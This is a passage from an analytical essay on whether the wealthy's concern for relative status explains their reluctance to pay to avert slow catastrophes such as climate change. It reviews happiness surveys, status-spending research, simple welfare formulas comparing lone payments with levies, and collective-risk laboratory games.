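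They then ran experiments to test whether having more makes people want more. Participants imagined starting a new life in a fictional society called Bimboola. The researchers randomly made some of them wealthy, and these participants chose among mansions, sports cars and luxury skiing holidays. The others chose among shabby houses, old cars and outings such as half a day's window-shopping. Afterwards, the participants who had been made wealthy expressed a stronger desire for wealth than the others did. They also agreed more strongly that their wealth defined them, and Wang thinks this is why they wanted more of it.

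This supports the premise less than it first appears to. Someone may want a lot of money for what it buys. Wang and co-authors found a similar pattern for the desire for status, but people can want status more without being more willing to give up income for it. A person who wants both more comfort and more rank than someone else may have the same γ. With 150,000 respondents, even a tiny difference between classes would be statistically detectable. Nobody in Bimboola actually became rich, and people who have just spent several minutes choosing a mansion may simply be thinking about luxury.

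Another set of experiments suggests the opposite. As PsyPost reports, the psychologist Philip Mazzocco had participants write about either a Black or a white character. Those who wrote about a Black character rated that character's social status lower and were more eager to buy high-status products themselves. Mazzocco concludes that people dislike feeling low in status and try to compensate by buying such products. Both results can be true, since wanting a flashy television is different from wanting a fortune. But if a few minutes of imagination can raise or lower the desire for status, we can learn little from such experiments about people who have been rich for decades.

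In a European survey of about 19,000 people in paid work, conducted in 18 countries in 2006 and 2007, the rich said they compared their incomes with other people's less than others did. *Who Compares to Whom* (Clark and Senik, 2009) reports that a quarter of all respondents said comparing incomes was "not at all important", while 28 percent put its importance in the top three of seven levels. When the rich did compare, they were happier than average. "Rich" here only means being near the top of eleven income bands, the highest of which would include both a well-paid surgeon and a billionaire.

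The rich may also be more reluctant to admit to comparing. *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) gave Americans pairs of imaginary situations that differed in their own income, the national average, and what other people thought they earned. When participants answered for themselves, they preferred, on average, to be thought poorer. In another version, participants predicted the most common answer and earned about $2 if they were right. Their predictions implied the opposite preference, with people willing to give up 0.26 percent of their income to be thought 1 percent richer.

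Bottan and colleagues conclude that people hide their vanity when asked directly. People may instead think others are vainer than they are themselves, in which case the predictions exaggerate how much people care. Even the predictions imply that participants would give up only 0.16 percent of their income to lower the national average by 1 percent, a γ of about 0.16 under the ratio formula. Some participants may have liked the idea of richer compatriots for other reasons, such as better public services.

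How much people care about rank may depend more on the amount of inequality around them than on their own place in it. *Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2022) reports experiments with 321 and 596 participants in which economic inequality increased the desire for wealth and status. If it does so for rich and poor alike, growing fortunes at the top would make everyone care more about rank without making the rich unusual.

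### Happiness at high incomes

Matthew Killingsworth, a happiness researcher at the Wharton School, has found no income above which more money stops going with greater happiness. For *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), he collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans about how they felt at particular moments. Well-being rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same improvement, and the line was as steep above $75,000 a year as below it. If happiness had stopped rising at a modest income, the continued pursuit of money by the rich would have looked like a contest for rank, or a mistake.

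This contradicted a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who had found that day-to-day happiness levelled off at around that income. Killingsworth and Kahneman later reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They found that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off near $100,000 for an unhappy minority, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine.

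These results fit a concern for rank and a concern for absolute living standards equally well. A person with twice the income can afford twice as much, and their income is also twice as high relative to the average. In the formula from the satisfaction surveys, doubling one's own income adds a × ln 2 whatever the value of b, the weight on other people's income. If everyone in the sample has the same reference income, we can estimate a by comparing richer and poorer people, but not b.

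The results do count against two simpler versions of the status account. If people cared only about their percentile in the national distribution, happiness should flatten at the top, because an American who goes from $10 million to $1 billion overtakes only about one percent of the population. If rich people cared only about how they compare with people as rich as they are, the average millionaire would be in the middle of the group and no happier than the average clerk. To fit the results, a status account must therefore assume that people care about how far ahead they are, and that they compare themselves with some less wealthy people, such as siblings or old schoolfriends.

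Killingsworth later extended the comparison to much richer people. Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people earning $15,000 to $30,000, about 4.6 for those earning around $100,000, and between 5.5 and 6 for people worth millions or billions. On these figures, the gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and the middle is almost three times the gap between the middle and the poor.

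The wealthy people in this comparison came from two earlier studies. One covered 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans, each worth over $125 million (roughly $400 million in today's money). The other, *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), analysed two surveys of millionaires in 17 countries, which a financial institution had commissioned for commercial purposes.

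Among the millionaires, extra wealth made little difference to life satisfaction. The first survey covered 2,129 people worth at least $1.5 million. Those worth $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than those worth less than $3 million. Compared with that lowest group, those worth $8 million to $14.9 million were more satisfied by 0.15 standard deviations, a small difference, and those worth even more were more satisfied by 0.10, which could be due to chance. In the second survey, of 2,026 people worth at least $1 million, only those worth $10 million or more were clearly more satisfied, by 0.16 standard deviations.

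These small differences cast some doubt on the large gap Killingsworth found between ordinary earners and millionaires. In the general sample, a four- or fivefold rise in income goes with about half a point more satisfaction. In the first millionaire survey, average satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 across the wealth bands, even though the minimum wealth in the top band was more than five times that in the lowest. Part of that gap may therefore come from differences between the surveys, which covered different countries in different years. Wealth is also not the same as income, and over a third of the people in the first millionaire survey said they earned less than $50,000 a year.

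The second survey also asked millionaires how much more wealth would make them one point happier on a scale of 1 to 10. The most common answer, from 37 percent, was that no increase would. 22 percent said they would need to double their wealth, and 18 percent said they would need 50 percent more. When asked what it would take to reach a perfect 10, they most often said ten times as much wealth. People at every level of wealth gave similar answers, so someone with $10 million typically wanted a far larger sum than someone with $1 million.

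That could reflect a competition in which the target keeps rising, but the logarithmic relationship would produce the same pattern in someone who doesn't compare at all, since each point of happiness then takes the same percentage increase. The 37 percent are also hard to interpret because, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, they may have been content with what they had or may have thought that no realistic sum would help.

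Donnelly and colleagues suggest that wealth may make millionaires happier by giving them status or more control over their lives, but they had no data to separate the two. The people from the Forbes list said that money made them happier when they used it to help others, and that it gave them more freedom to choose their leisure and friends. In *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires*, Smeets, Whillans and colleagues found that affluent Dutch people worked as much as the general population. But the millionaires in their first study spent more of their leisure on active pursuits such as exercise and volunteering, and differences of this kind were related to life satisfaction. Helping others, having more freedom and spending leisure actively don't require outranking anybody, although few people would tell an interviewer that they enjoy their money because others have less.

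Happier people may also be more likely to get rich. Killingsworth told CBS News that it was an open question why the wealthy were so much happier.

### Pay and spending at the top

Companies commonly set executives' pay by reference to what similar companies pay. A chief executive who earns less than the median of this peer group has an obvious grievance, which may reflect a concern for rank, but the comparison also shows what another employer might offer. John Bizjak, Michael Lemmon and Lalitha Naveen found in a 2008 paper that these comparisons had a considerable effect on pay. They concluded that companies mostly used them to judge what they had to pay to keep their executives, rather than to justify raises that performance had not earned.

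This does not rule out wounded pride as a motive. An executive who uses an outside offer to win a raise may care mostly about overtaking a rival. A better test would be whether executives turn down higher pay at a company where they would rank low among their peers, as Frank's *Choosing the Right Pond* suggests they would. The studies that come closest to isolating the effect of rank, such as the one by Card and colleagues in California, concern ordinary employees.

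Spending by the rich has attracted more research, largely because it may affect everyone else. Frank, Adam Seth Levine and Oege Dijk model what they call an expenditure cascade, in which a household's spending depends partly on its own long-run income and partly on what the households just above it spend. If each income group spends 30 cents more for every extra dollar spent by the group above, and the richest group spends $100 more per household, the next group spends $30 more, the third $9 more, and the fourth $2.70 more. If each group instead spent 90 cents more for every extra dollar, the fourth would spend about $73 more.

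Frank, Levine and Dijk tested this with American census data from 1990 and 2000. They found larger increases in bankruptcies, divorces and long commutes in states and large counties where inequality had grown more, and took these as signs that families were stretching to keep up. These are indirect measures, and bankruptcy and divorce have many other causes. In a 2016 paper, Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse measured spending directly and found that American households below the top spent a larger share of their income when and where top incomes were higher.

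British data fit the theory less well. In *Relative Concerns for Consumption at the Top*, Quintana-Domeque and Wohlfart (2014) tested whether other households' food spending follows that of the rich, and found no sign of it among non-rich households as a whole. Food is a poor test, because neighbours rarely see it. A relationship did appear in densely populated counties, among less educated households, and in counties with relatively low inequality. The low-inequality result fits poorly with the idea that widening gaps put more pressure on those below, though perhaps people copy the rich only when the gap is small enough for them to do so.

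How people respond also depends on who gets richer. Ghiglino and Langtry (2026), in *Status substitution and conspicuous consumption*, review findings that seem to conflict. Among Americans with the same income, people spend less on visible goods when others of their race in their state earn more. But other studies found that people spend more on such goods when the incomes of their neighbours or of other social groups rise.

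Cascades would help explain how the habits of the rich spread, as Kempf argues, but they are not evidence that the rich care mainly about rank. Cascades depend on how much everyone else imitates people richer than themselves. In the model of Frank and co-authors, the richest household has nobody above it to imitate.

One finding in Ghiglino and Langtry's review does concern the better-off. Working with South African data, Wolfhard Kaus reported in 2013 that people with higher incomes adjust their spending on status goods more strongly to the incomes of others. It would be natural to conclude that they care more about status, but Ghiglino and Langtry's own model shows why this doesn't follow. In it, people dislike spending less or more on status goods than their neighbours do, and such spending is a smaller burden for those with higher incomes. If the neighbours' standard rises by one unit,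 and the prestige of the person's social group stays the same, the person's own spending rises by

βw / (1 + βw)

where w is income and β is how strongly the person dislikes being out of line. With β equal to 1, someone with an income of 1 spends half a unit more, and someone with an income of 9 spends 0.9 more. The richer person reacts almost twice as strongly with exactly the same tastes, because keeping up costs them less.

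### Whether status-seekers become rich

People who badly want status may work longer hours, take more risks and choose better-paid careers. The best evidence that such ambition raises income comes from a study of the desire for money rather than rank. In 2003 Carol Nickerson and colleagues, including Kahneman, reported on people who had entered selective American colleges in 1976. Those who had said as students that being very well off financially was important to them tended to have higher incomes about two decades later. Some of them presumably wanted to outdo their classmates, but others may have wanted security or a nice house.

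Wanting rank could even make people less wealthy, if they accept lower pay to be near the top of a firm, as Frank argues. The owner of the biggest car dealership in a small town may care more about status than an anonymous millionaire in Manhattan.

The personality traits that people associate with ruthless climbers also don't reliably bring power. Cameron Anderson and colleagues measured students' personalities before their careers began and assessed their power at work about 14 years later. They reported in 2020 that selfish, aggressive and manipulative people had not gained more power than others, while extraverts had. In *Positional Income Concerns* (2014), Friehe, Mechtel and Pannenberg found that how much people in Germany compare incomes is related to agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. Any of these traits might also affect a career, so status-seekers could be overrepresented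 among the rich even if their concern for status didn't help them get rich.

Comparing self-made millionaires with heirs would be informative, since selection should affect only those who earned their money. About a quarter of respondents in each of Donnelly and colleagues' surveys named inheritance as a main source of their wealth. Those with more earned sources of wealth were slightly happier, but the surveys did not measure how much either group cared about rank.

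### Billionaires and the limits of surveys

Household surveys include very few rich people, because the rich are rare and less likely than others to respond. Donnelly and colleagues note that only 0.67 percent of respondents in the German panel survey behind several studies of relative income reported a household income above $120,000. In a review of 31 studies of income and well-being, only one study included anyone earning more than $150,000.

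The problem is far worse for billionaires. There are just over 3,300 of them, according to a report by the bank UBS summarised in *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world* (Hong, 2026). That is roughly one person in every 2.5 million, so a random survey of 150,000 people around the world would most likely include none. UBS did get answers from 111 billionaires, but the results Hong reports concern their investment plans.

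Claims about what billionaires want therefore rest on extrapolation or anecdote, and the anecdotes conflict. Kempf cites competition over yachts and spaceships. But Jeff Bezos also reportedly invested in Altos Labs, a cellular rejuvenation company that launched with $3 billion, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed a company that hopes to extend human life. A longer life is valuable regardless of how long other people live, although investors may also expect to make money from these companies.

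The argument about inaction does not require the wealthy to care more about rank than other people do. If they care about it equally but have more influence, their concern will have more effect. In *The Desire for Social Status and Economic Conservatism among Affluent Americans*, Thal (2020) found that affluent Americans with a stronger desire for status were more economically conservative. Affluent people randomly exposed to the kind of status competition common on social media also became more conservative. This is evidence that concern for rank affects the politics of well-off people, but not that rank is their main concern or that they care about it more than poorer people do.

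On this evidence, only a weaker form of the premise is plausible. The wealthy very probably care about rank, and there is no good reason to think they care much less than other people. Whether they care more is unclear, because the studies disagree and those that find a difference mostly don't measure how willing people are to give up income for rank. A γ of around 0.4 to 0.6 is a reasonable working assumption for the wealthy too, but the estimate comes from people who are not rich, and it is as consistent with caring mainly about living standards as with caring mainly about rank.

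## Working out what a person who cares about rank will pay

According to premises 2 and 3, a slow catastrophe leaves the rank of the wealthy intact, while paying to avert it lowers their rank. Even if both premises are true, the wealthy may have good reason to pay. Someone with a γ of 0.5 gets half the benefit of extra consumption from what it buys, and a catastrophe that makes everyone poorer takes that half away. Given a formula for well-being, we can calculate how much such a person would pay.

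Davis and Skott (2011), in *Positional goods, climate change and the social returns to investment*, use a convenient one:

z = c − γc̄ + x

Here z is a person's well-being, c is their own consumption, c̄ is the average consumption of their reference group, and x is a good that everyone shares, such as clean air or a stable climate. The formula adds a shared good to the subtraction formula from the survey research.

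Suppose that γ is 0.5, that each person stands to lose 10, and that the group is so large that one person's payment has no noticeable effect on the average. Suppose also that this payment is certain to avert the whole loss. That is unrealistic for one person facing climate change, but it rules out free-riding and the worry that paying would be futile, so any remaining reluctance comes from a concern for rank.

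### Four cases

Suppose a threat would cut everyone's consumption by 10. If nobody pays to avert it, a person's own loss lowers their well-being by 10, but the fall of 10 in the average raises it by 5. Their net loss is 5. If one person alone pays p to avert the threat, the average stays where it was, so their well-being falls by the full p. They will therefore pay at most 5, whereas someone indifferent to rank would pay up to 10.

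Under a binding levy, everyone's consumption falls by p, and so does the average, so the payment now lowers well-being by only half as much. A levy of 10 lowers well-being by 5, the same as the catastrophe would, so 10 is the most the person will accept. Davis and Skott explain that concern for rank makes no difference here because comparison with others shrinks the cost and the benefit equally when both consist of consumption.

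A threat that would damage everyone's health but leave their consumption unchanged would not lower average consumption, so the person's loss is the full 10. A lone payer again bears the full cost of each unit paid and will pay up to 10. Under a levy, each unit costs half as much, so the person will accept a levy of up to 20.

| Threat | Most a person will pay alone | Largest levy they will accept |
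|---|---|---|
| Everyone's consumption falls by L = 10 | 5, or (1 − γ)L | 10, or L |
| Everyone loses a shared good worth L = 10 | 10, or L | 20, or L/(1 − γ) |

Someone indifferent to rank would pay 10 in every case. Concern for rank lowers the payment only when a person pays alone to avert a shared fall in consumption, so only that case supports the status argument.

Even then, caring about rank changes the decision only if protection costs between 5 and 10. If it costs less than 5, the person who cares about rank will still buy it, and if it costs more than 10, nobody will. Caring about rank could explain why someone refuses to spend 1 to save 10 only if γ were above 0.9, well above the estimates of 0.4 to 0.6 for ordinary people.

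Climate change can lower consumption, by ruining harvests and flooding houses, and worsen health. If each accounts for half of a loss worth 10, a person with a γ of 0.5 would pay up to 7.5 alone to prevent it and would accept a levy of up to 15 if everyone else paid it too.

### What a shared good is worth

These results depend on the formula's definition of "worth 10", which is that people would give up 10 units of their own consumption for clean air while everyone else's consumption stayed the same. That figure already allows for the status they would lose by consuming less than others.

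Frank and Sunstein (2001), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, start instead with what safety is worth apart from status. In their example, two workers, Smith and Jones, can each choose a safe job at $300 a week or a risky one at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week. Each also gains satisfaction worth $100 from earning more than the other, and loses the same amount from earning less. Each gets total satisfaction worth $400 if both take the safe job and $350 if both take the risky one. If only one takes the risky job, that worker gets $450 and the other gets $300. Each is better off in the risky job whatever the other does, so both take it and end up with $350. If they didn't care about rank, both would choose the safe job.

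In this example, concern for rank does discourage people from paying alone for something non-positional. The formula gives the same result if clean air is worth 10 units of what consumption provides apart from status. With a γ of 0.5, half the value of each unit of a person's own consumption comes from status, so they would give up only 5 units for clean air if they paid alone, but would accept a levy of 10 on everyone.

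This second interpretation is better for asking how people would behave if they stopped caring about rank. Under it, concern for rank halves lone payments against both kinds of loss, so the status argument is somewhat stronger than it appears in the table. But under either interpretation, people who care about rank will accept a levy twice as large as their lone payment, and at least as large as the levy someone indifferent to rank would accept.

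### How much more people will pay together

Amartya Sen criticised economists for using a "Lone Ranger" model, in which they ask what each person would pay to protect nature without considering whether others would pay too. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2013), in *State-Variable Public Goods and Social Comparisons over Time*, calculate how much this matters for people who care about relative consumption, using the climate as their main example. If people know that everyone else will pay the same amount, the amount they would pay for a little more of a public good is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). With a γ of 0.5, it doubles.

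Frank and Sunstein use a smaller adjustment. Citing a Dutch study that put the weight people give to others' incomes at about one third, they estimate that a worker who would pay $1,000 a year for a safer job if no one else did would pay about $333 more if everyone else made similar payments. But this counts only the effect of other people's first $1,000. If they also pay the extra $333, the worker gains relative to them again and would pay another $111, and so on. The total comes to $1,500, which is $1,000 multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), with γ equal to one third.

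The levy's advantage shrinks if it misses part of the reference group, such as rivals abroad. With γ = 0.5 and a levy on only half the group, the most a person will accept falls from 20 to 13.3 for the shared good, and from 10 to 6.7 for the shared fall in consumption.

Other economists dispute the adjustment. Kniesner and Viscusi (2002), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that relative economic position does not matter. *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, another reply to Frank and Sunstein, argues that the direction of the effect depends on what people compare and with whom.

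The objection about what people compare is serious for protection that people buy individually. If they compare their safety as well as their incomes, each of them values becoming safer less when everyone else does too. In the Costa Rican survey, γ was 0.45 for income and 0.41 for insurance. With those values, people would pay only about 7 percent more for insurance if everyone had to buy it than if they bought it alone. If insurance were not positional at all, they would pay 82 percent more. The objection matters less for the climate, because neighbours share the same weather, though they may well compare individual protection such as air conditioners.

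People may also be willing to pay more if others pay too, for reasons unrelated to rank. Baker and Sunstein (2024), in *The Coordination Value of Regulation*, point out that a lone contribution may seem futile, that people value one another's safety, and that many will cooperate only if others do. They also cite a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in which users wanted $59 to give up TikTok alone for a month but would have paid $28 for everyone in their community to give it up. Fear of being left out seems a more likely explanation than concern for status.

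### Threats that hit the rich less, or more

Suppose now that people lose different amounts. Average consumption falls by 10, but a rich person with ample savings and a house on high ground loses only 4. Their own loss lowers their well-being by 4 and the fall in the average raises it by 5, so they gain 1 overall and will pay nothing. If they would instead lose 30 while the average falls by 10, their net loss is 25, and they will pay up to 25 alone. A rich person indifferent to rank would pay up to 4 in the first situation and 30 in the second.

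The rich person who loses 4 comes out ahead only by comparison with people who lose more. If they compare themselves only with other rich people who also lose 4, the group's average falls by 4, their net loss is 2, and they will pay up to 2. This case is probably more realistic, since people seem to care most about comparisons within narrow groups. Even without a concern for rank, members of a well-insulated elite would pay at most 4 to avert an average loss of 10, so they have little reason to pay either way.

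Concern for rank therefore discourages payment most when the losses fall on poorer people with whom the rich compare themselves. For example, a drought that raises food prices hurts poor households more, because they spend a much larger share of their budgets on food.

Some catastrophes hit the rich hardest. In *The Great Leveler*, the historian Walter Scheidel argues that since the Stone Age only violent shocks have significantly reduced inequality. These are mainly mass-mobilisation wars, revolutions, state collapse and plagues, which have repeatedly destroyed the fortunes of the rich. In Stanford University's article *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, Scheidel gives the example of the Second World War. It brought the United States massive tax increases and state intervention in the economy, which benefited workers and harmed the interests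 of the top 1 percent.

For threats like these, premise 2 fails, and concern for rank gives the rich another reason to act. If status strongly influenced what elites do, they should try harder to prevent wars and revolutions than soil erosion. Perhaps they do, but the governments that went to war in 1914 included plenty of wealthy men. Few of them probably expected people like themselves to lose so much in the war, so the example is better evidence of their foresight than of their motives.

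A slow catastrophe may also start in one category and end in another. Decades of crop failure that mostly hurt the poor could eventually bring down the state, and the fortunes of the rich with it. A rich person who expected this would have a reason to pay early, unless they expected to die first and didn't care about their heirs.

The subtraction formula becomes unreliable when losses are very large. Suppose everyone has 100 and would lose 90. Under the subtraction formula, a person with a γ of 0.5 would pay at most 45 to prevent the loss for everyone if nobody else contributed. The ratio formula used in the survey research gives about 68. If everyone would lose 99, the subtraction formula gives 49.5 and the ratio formula gives 90. The ratio formula seems more plausible here, because starving people get little comfort from knowing that their neighbours are starving too. For a loss of 10,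 the two formulas give almost the same answer, 5 and 5.1.

A catastrophe that kills everyone within their lifetime would also end the rank of someone who cares only about being ahead of other people, so premise 2 cannot be true of such a catastrophe. If extinction comes after their death, they can enjoy their rank for life, but then a lack of concern for future people explains their inaction, whether or not they care about status.

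### If only the order matters

In the formula, every unit by which a person falls behind matters. Other models use only a person's rank, so it makes no difference whether the next person is ahead by a dollar or a billion.

Someone who cared only about their rank would pay nothing to avert a loss that left everyone's rank unchanged. But they could also give money away without losing anything they cared about, as long as nobody overtook them. A person worth $10 billion could give away almost $1 billion and keep the same rank if the next richest person had $9 billion. Premise 3 therefore fails for anyone with a comfortable lead.

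People who care about rank presumably care about consumption too. Suppose they value each place in the order at 2 units of consumption, and everyone stands to lose 10 units. If the nearest rival is 20 units behind, a person paying alone can pay the full 10 without losing a place. But if rivals follow at intervals of 3 units, a payment of 5 lets one rival past, for a total loss of 7. Any payment above 6 lets at least two past and brings the total loss above 10, so this person will pay at most 6.

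Gaps between neighbouring fortunes tend to be widest at the very top. If only the order mattered, the richest would be the freest to give, and the pressure not to fall behind would be greater among the merely well-off. The very rich would also have no status reason to fear levelling, since a war that halved every fortune would not change their order.

Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, tested whether people compete in this way. They put 224 participants at the University of Essex into groups of four. In each round, participants earned tokens worth 50 pence by dragging sliders across a screen, and could spend them on "decals", digital images that did nothing except appear when the group compared purchases. In the last five rounds, they could revise their purchase after seeing what the others had bought. Someone who cared only about their place would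 have spent exactly one token more than the person ranked just below them.

Only about a third of the testable purchases fitted this prediction, and letting participants revise their purchases barely changed that share. Most made no change, and those who did moved away from the cheapest way of holding their place slightly more often than towards it. On average, buyers spent about one more token for each one-token rise in the others' average. In the model that fitted best, people compare themselves with each member of the group separately, mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, and become less sensitive to further differences as the gap widens.

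This is fairly good evidence against a concern for order alone, although the stakes were small and Freer and colleagues concede that decals are a rather bland status good. It does not confirm the average-based formula either, since a simple average gave no useful predictions of spending in their setting. The formula is better suited to working out how much a loss or payment hurts someone than to predicting how much people will spend on showing off.

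If people mind falling behind more than they enjoy being ahead, paying alone becomes even less attractive. Suppose being behind hurts twice as much as the formula assumes. Someone who starts level with the group would then pay at most 3.3 alone, rather than 5, to avert the shared fall in consumption. They would still accept a levy of 10, because nobody falls behind when everyone pays.

### If people judge their status by their wealth

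In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests a hypothesis that would undermine premise 2 in a different way, which is that humans evolved to judge their overall standing in the wider community by their absolute wealth. Before the industrial revolution, average wealth differed little between societies over the long run, so a person who was rich in absolute terms was usually rich compared with their neighbours. Growth has since made almost everyone in rich countries wealthy by ancestral standards, and Hanson thinks this has led them to overestimate their relative status.

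Hanson discusses growth rather than decline, but a commenter at Overcoming Bias asks whether stagnation would make people feel that they were losing status. The hypothesis seems to imply that it would. In that case, other people's losses would not console anyone, because nobody would sense that their relative position was unchanged. A shared fall of 10 would hurt as much as a private one, and a person would pay up to 10 to avert it even if nobody else paid. Hanson also says that people who feel high in status discount the future less, which should make them more willing to pay to avert a slow threat.

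The same mistake would remove the advantage of a levy. People would feel that they lost status by paying even when everyone paid, so they would accept a levy of at most 10 for the shared good, rather than 20. This may be one reason the rich resist levies that leave their rank unchanged.

Hanson argues that the hypothesis explains why people in industrial societies live longer, fight less, spend more years in school and have fewer children. Several readers reply that wealth could explain these trends by itself, since it cushions people against misfortune and leaves them time for things other than survival. The objection is strong because Hanson's trends do not separate the effect of being rich from that of feeling high in status. The hypothesis also fits badly with the Finnish survey by Xu and colleagues, in which nine in ten people underestimated their national income rank. Finland is rich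 by historical standards, so if Hanson is right, people there should overestimate their rank, unless their vague sense of status has little to do with the rank they guess in a survey.

Hanson limits the hypothesis to status in the wider community, and says that people have better clues about how they compare with particular associates. If the rich mainly compare themselves with other rich people they know, they will notice when everyone's fortunes shrink together, and the calculations based on the formula still apply.

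### Status spending and conservation across generations

The calculations so far treat a person's concern for the shared good as fixed. Blampied, Cafferata and Davila-Fernandez (2025) let it change over time in *Veblen effects and broken windows in an environmental OLG model*. In an overlapping generations (OLG) model, each generation's choices affect the next. People in this model live for two periods. When young, they divide their income between consumption, which damages the environment, and conservation, which improves it. When old, they benefit from the environment that results.

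A person's lifetime well-being is

ln(c − vc̃) + π ln(e)

where c is their own consumption, c̃ is the consumption of a richer group they look up to, and e is the quality of the environment in their old age. The weight on the richer group's consumption, v, plays a role similar to that of γ, and π measures how much people value the environment.

The more the richer group consumes, the more a person must consume to get the same satisfaction. People respond partly by consuming more and conserving less. Their extra consumption is

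[π/(1 + π)] × vc̃

If people value the environment as much as consumption, π is 1. In that case, if v is 0.1 and the richer group consumes as much as the person's entire income, the person spends an extra 5 percent of their income on consumption instead of conservation.

The model also includes what Blampied and colleagues call a "broken windows" effect, after the theory that visible disorder in a neighbourhood makes residents withdraw and crime rise. As the environment deteriorates, people value it less. Status spending can therefore start a cycle in which people conserve less, the environment gets worse, and they see even less point in conserving it.

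The long-run outcome depends on the size of vc̃ relative to income. In the simulations, each unit of conservation improves the environment by 0.75 and each unit of consumption damages it by 1.5. At these rates, once vc̃ exceeds a third of income, the only steady state has environmental quality at or below zero, and people barely value the environment. If their values also respond strongly to the environment's condition, the economy may never settle, and environmental quality may fluctuate around a very low level.

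When people care little about status, the outcome depends on a "materialistic secular trend", an outside influence that reduces how much they value the environment. Without this trend, they end up valuing the environment about as much as consumption. When the trend is strong, they stop valuing the environment at all. When its strength is in between, there are two stable outcomes, one good and one bad, and a small shock can move the economy from either to the other.

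Blampied and colleagues say that these results are qualitative, because they did not calibrate the model to a real economy. The spiral also depends on the assumption that people care less about the environment as it gets worse. They might instead care more, as city dwellers sometimes do about their last park. To support this assumption, Blampied and colleagues show that emissions per person rise with wealth inequality across OECD countries but not among those with low emissions. Many other differences between countries could produce that pattern.

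They also find that a consumption tax does not affect the environment, because households respond by cutting conservation as well as consumption. This result seems to come from an algebraic slip. In their solution with the tax, households spend more than their income, because the equation for conservation leaves out the tax on status spending. With that corrected, the tax makes the environment slightly worse if the government does nothing useful with the revenue. If it spends the revenue on conservation, and households treat that spending as outside their control, the tax improves the environment.

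The model also holds the richer group's consumption fixed, so each household pays alone, cutting back while the richer group consumes as much as before. If a levy reduced the richer group's consumption too, the equation for extra consumption implies that status spending would fall in proportion.

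## Testing the argument in experiments with rich and poor players

If concern for rank works as the formulas suggest, people should be reluctant to pay alone, more willing when everybody pays, and least willing when the loss would mostly fall on others. Laboratory games played for real money can test these predictions, because researchers decide who starts out rich, what each player stands to lose and what the players know about one another. Many of these experiments are variants of the collective-risk game, which Manfred Milinski and co-authors introduced in 2008 as a small-scale model of preventing dangerous climate change.

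### The collective-risk game

Six students each start with €40 and play ten rounds. In every round, each puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, and everyone sees what the others gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever money they have left. If it holds less, they lose all their remaining money with a probability they know in advance. In the 2008 experiment, ten groups faced a 90 percent chance of loss, ten faced 50 percent and ten faced 10 percent.

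A player who gives €2 a round in a successful group ends up with €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player ends up with an average of €4 when the chance of loss is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. Compared with nobody giving, reaching the target this way therefore leaves a player better off on average at 90 percent, equally well off at 50 percent and worse off at 10 percent. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90 percent, one did at 50 percent and none did at 10 percent.

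Concern for rank is a poor explanation for the five failures at 90 percent risk. Suppose a player with a γ of 0.5 compares their money with that of the other five, who have each given €20, so this player's €20 will decide the outcome. Under the subtraction formula, paying gives a well-being of 20 − 0.5 × 20, or 10. Refusing gives a 10 percent chance of 40 − 10, or 30, and a 90 percent chance of zero because everyone loses everything, for an average of 3. The player is better off paying unless their γ is above about 0.89.

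At 50 percent, refusing is worth 15 on average and paying is worth 10, so concern for rank weighs against paying. Only one group succeeded at that probability, which fits the status argument but fits equally well with players not trusting the others to pay. Everyone in this experiment was equally rich, so it shows that a group can fail to protect itself without having an elite.

### Groups with rich and poor players

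In many of the unequal games, all players can lose all their money if the group misses the target, which would also erase the rich players' lead. The status argument assumes that a catastrophe leaves the elite's rank intact, so these games test it less directly than they seem to.

Milinski and co-authors ran one of the first such experiments in 2011, with 57 groups of six. Rich players had €40 to spend and another €60 at stake, and poor players had half as much of each. If a group contributed less than the €120 target, its players lost the money at stake with 90 percent probability. Every all-rich group reached the target, as did about 60 percent of the mixed groups. None of the all-poor groups did, but their players would have had to contribute all their spending money.

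In another version, groups also had to collect €60 by the fifth round or risk smaller losses during the game. Rich players gave more in mixed groups than in all-rich groups, making up for what the poor had not paid. Players who were anxious to preserve their lead over the poor would be unlikely to do this.

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues created inequality differently, by having a computer make everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In the unequal groups it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, so the first three entered the fourth round with €28 each and the others with €40. In the equal groups it took €6 from everybody. The 240 students then made their own choices for seven rounds, with a 50 percent chance of losing everything if the group fell short of €120.

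Five of ten equal groups succeeded, but only two of ten unequal ones. With so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. When players could twice make non-binding announcements of what they intended to give, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups succeeded. The failures therefore look more like a problem of trust than of status, because an announcement doesn't reduce the rank a player loses by contributing.

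Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the poor will not compensate for the inaction of the rich. In the unequal groups that failed, rich players paid an average of €12.83 and poor players €18.17. But the computer made €12 of each poor player's payments for them, so the poor chose to give only about €6, half as much as the rich. It is fair to call the rich inactive only if the forced payments count towards the poor players' share. Tavoni and colleagues intended them to count, because they modelled the rich players on countries that got rich while using up more of the atmosphere.

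Ninety percent of the poor players said the rich should contribute more than the poor in the rounds that players controlled, compared with 62 percent of the rich players. People who prefer whichever rule costs them less would answer this way even if they didn't care about rank.

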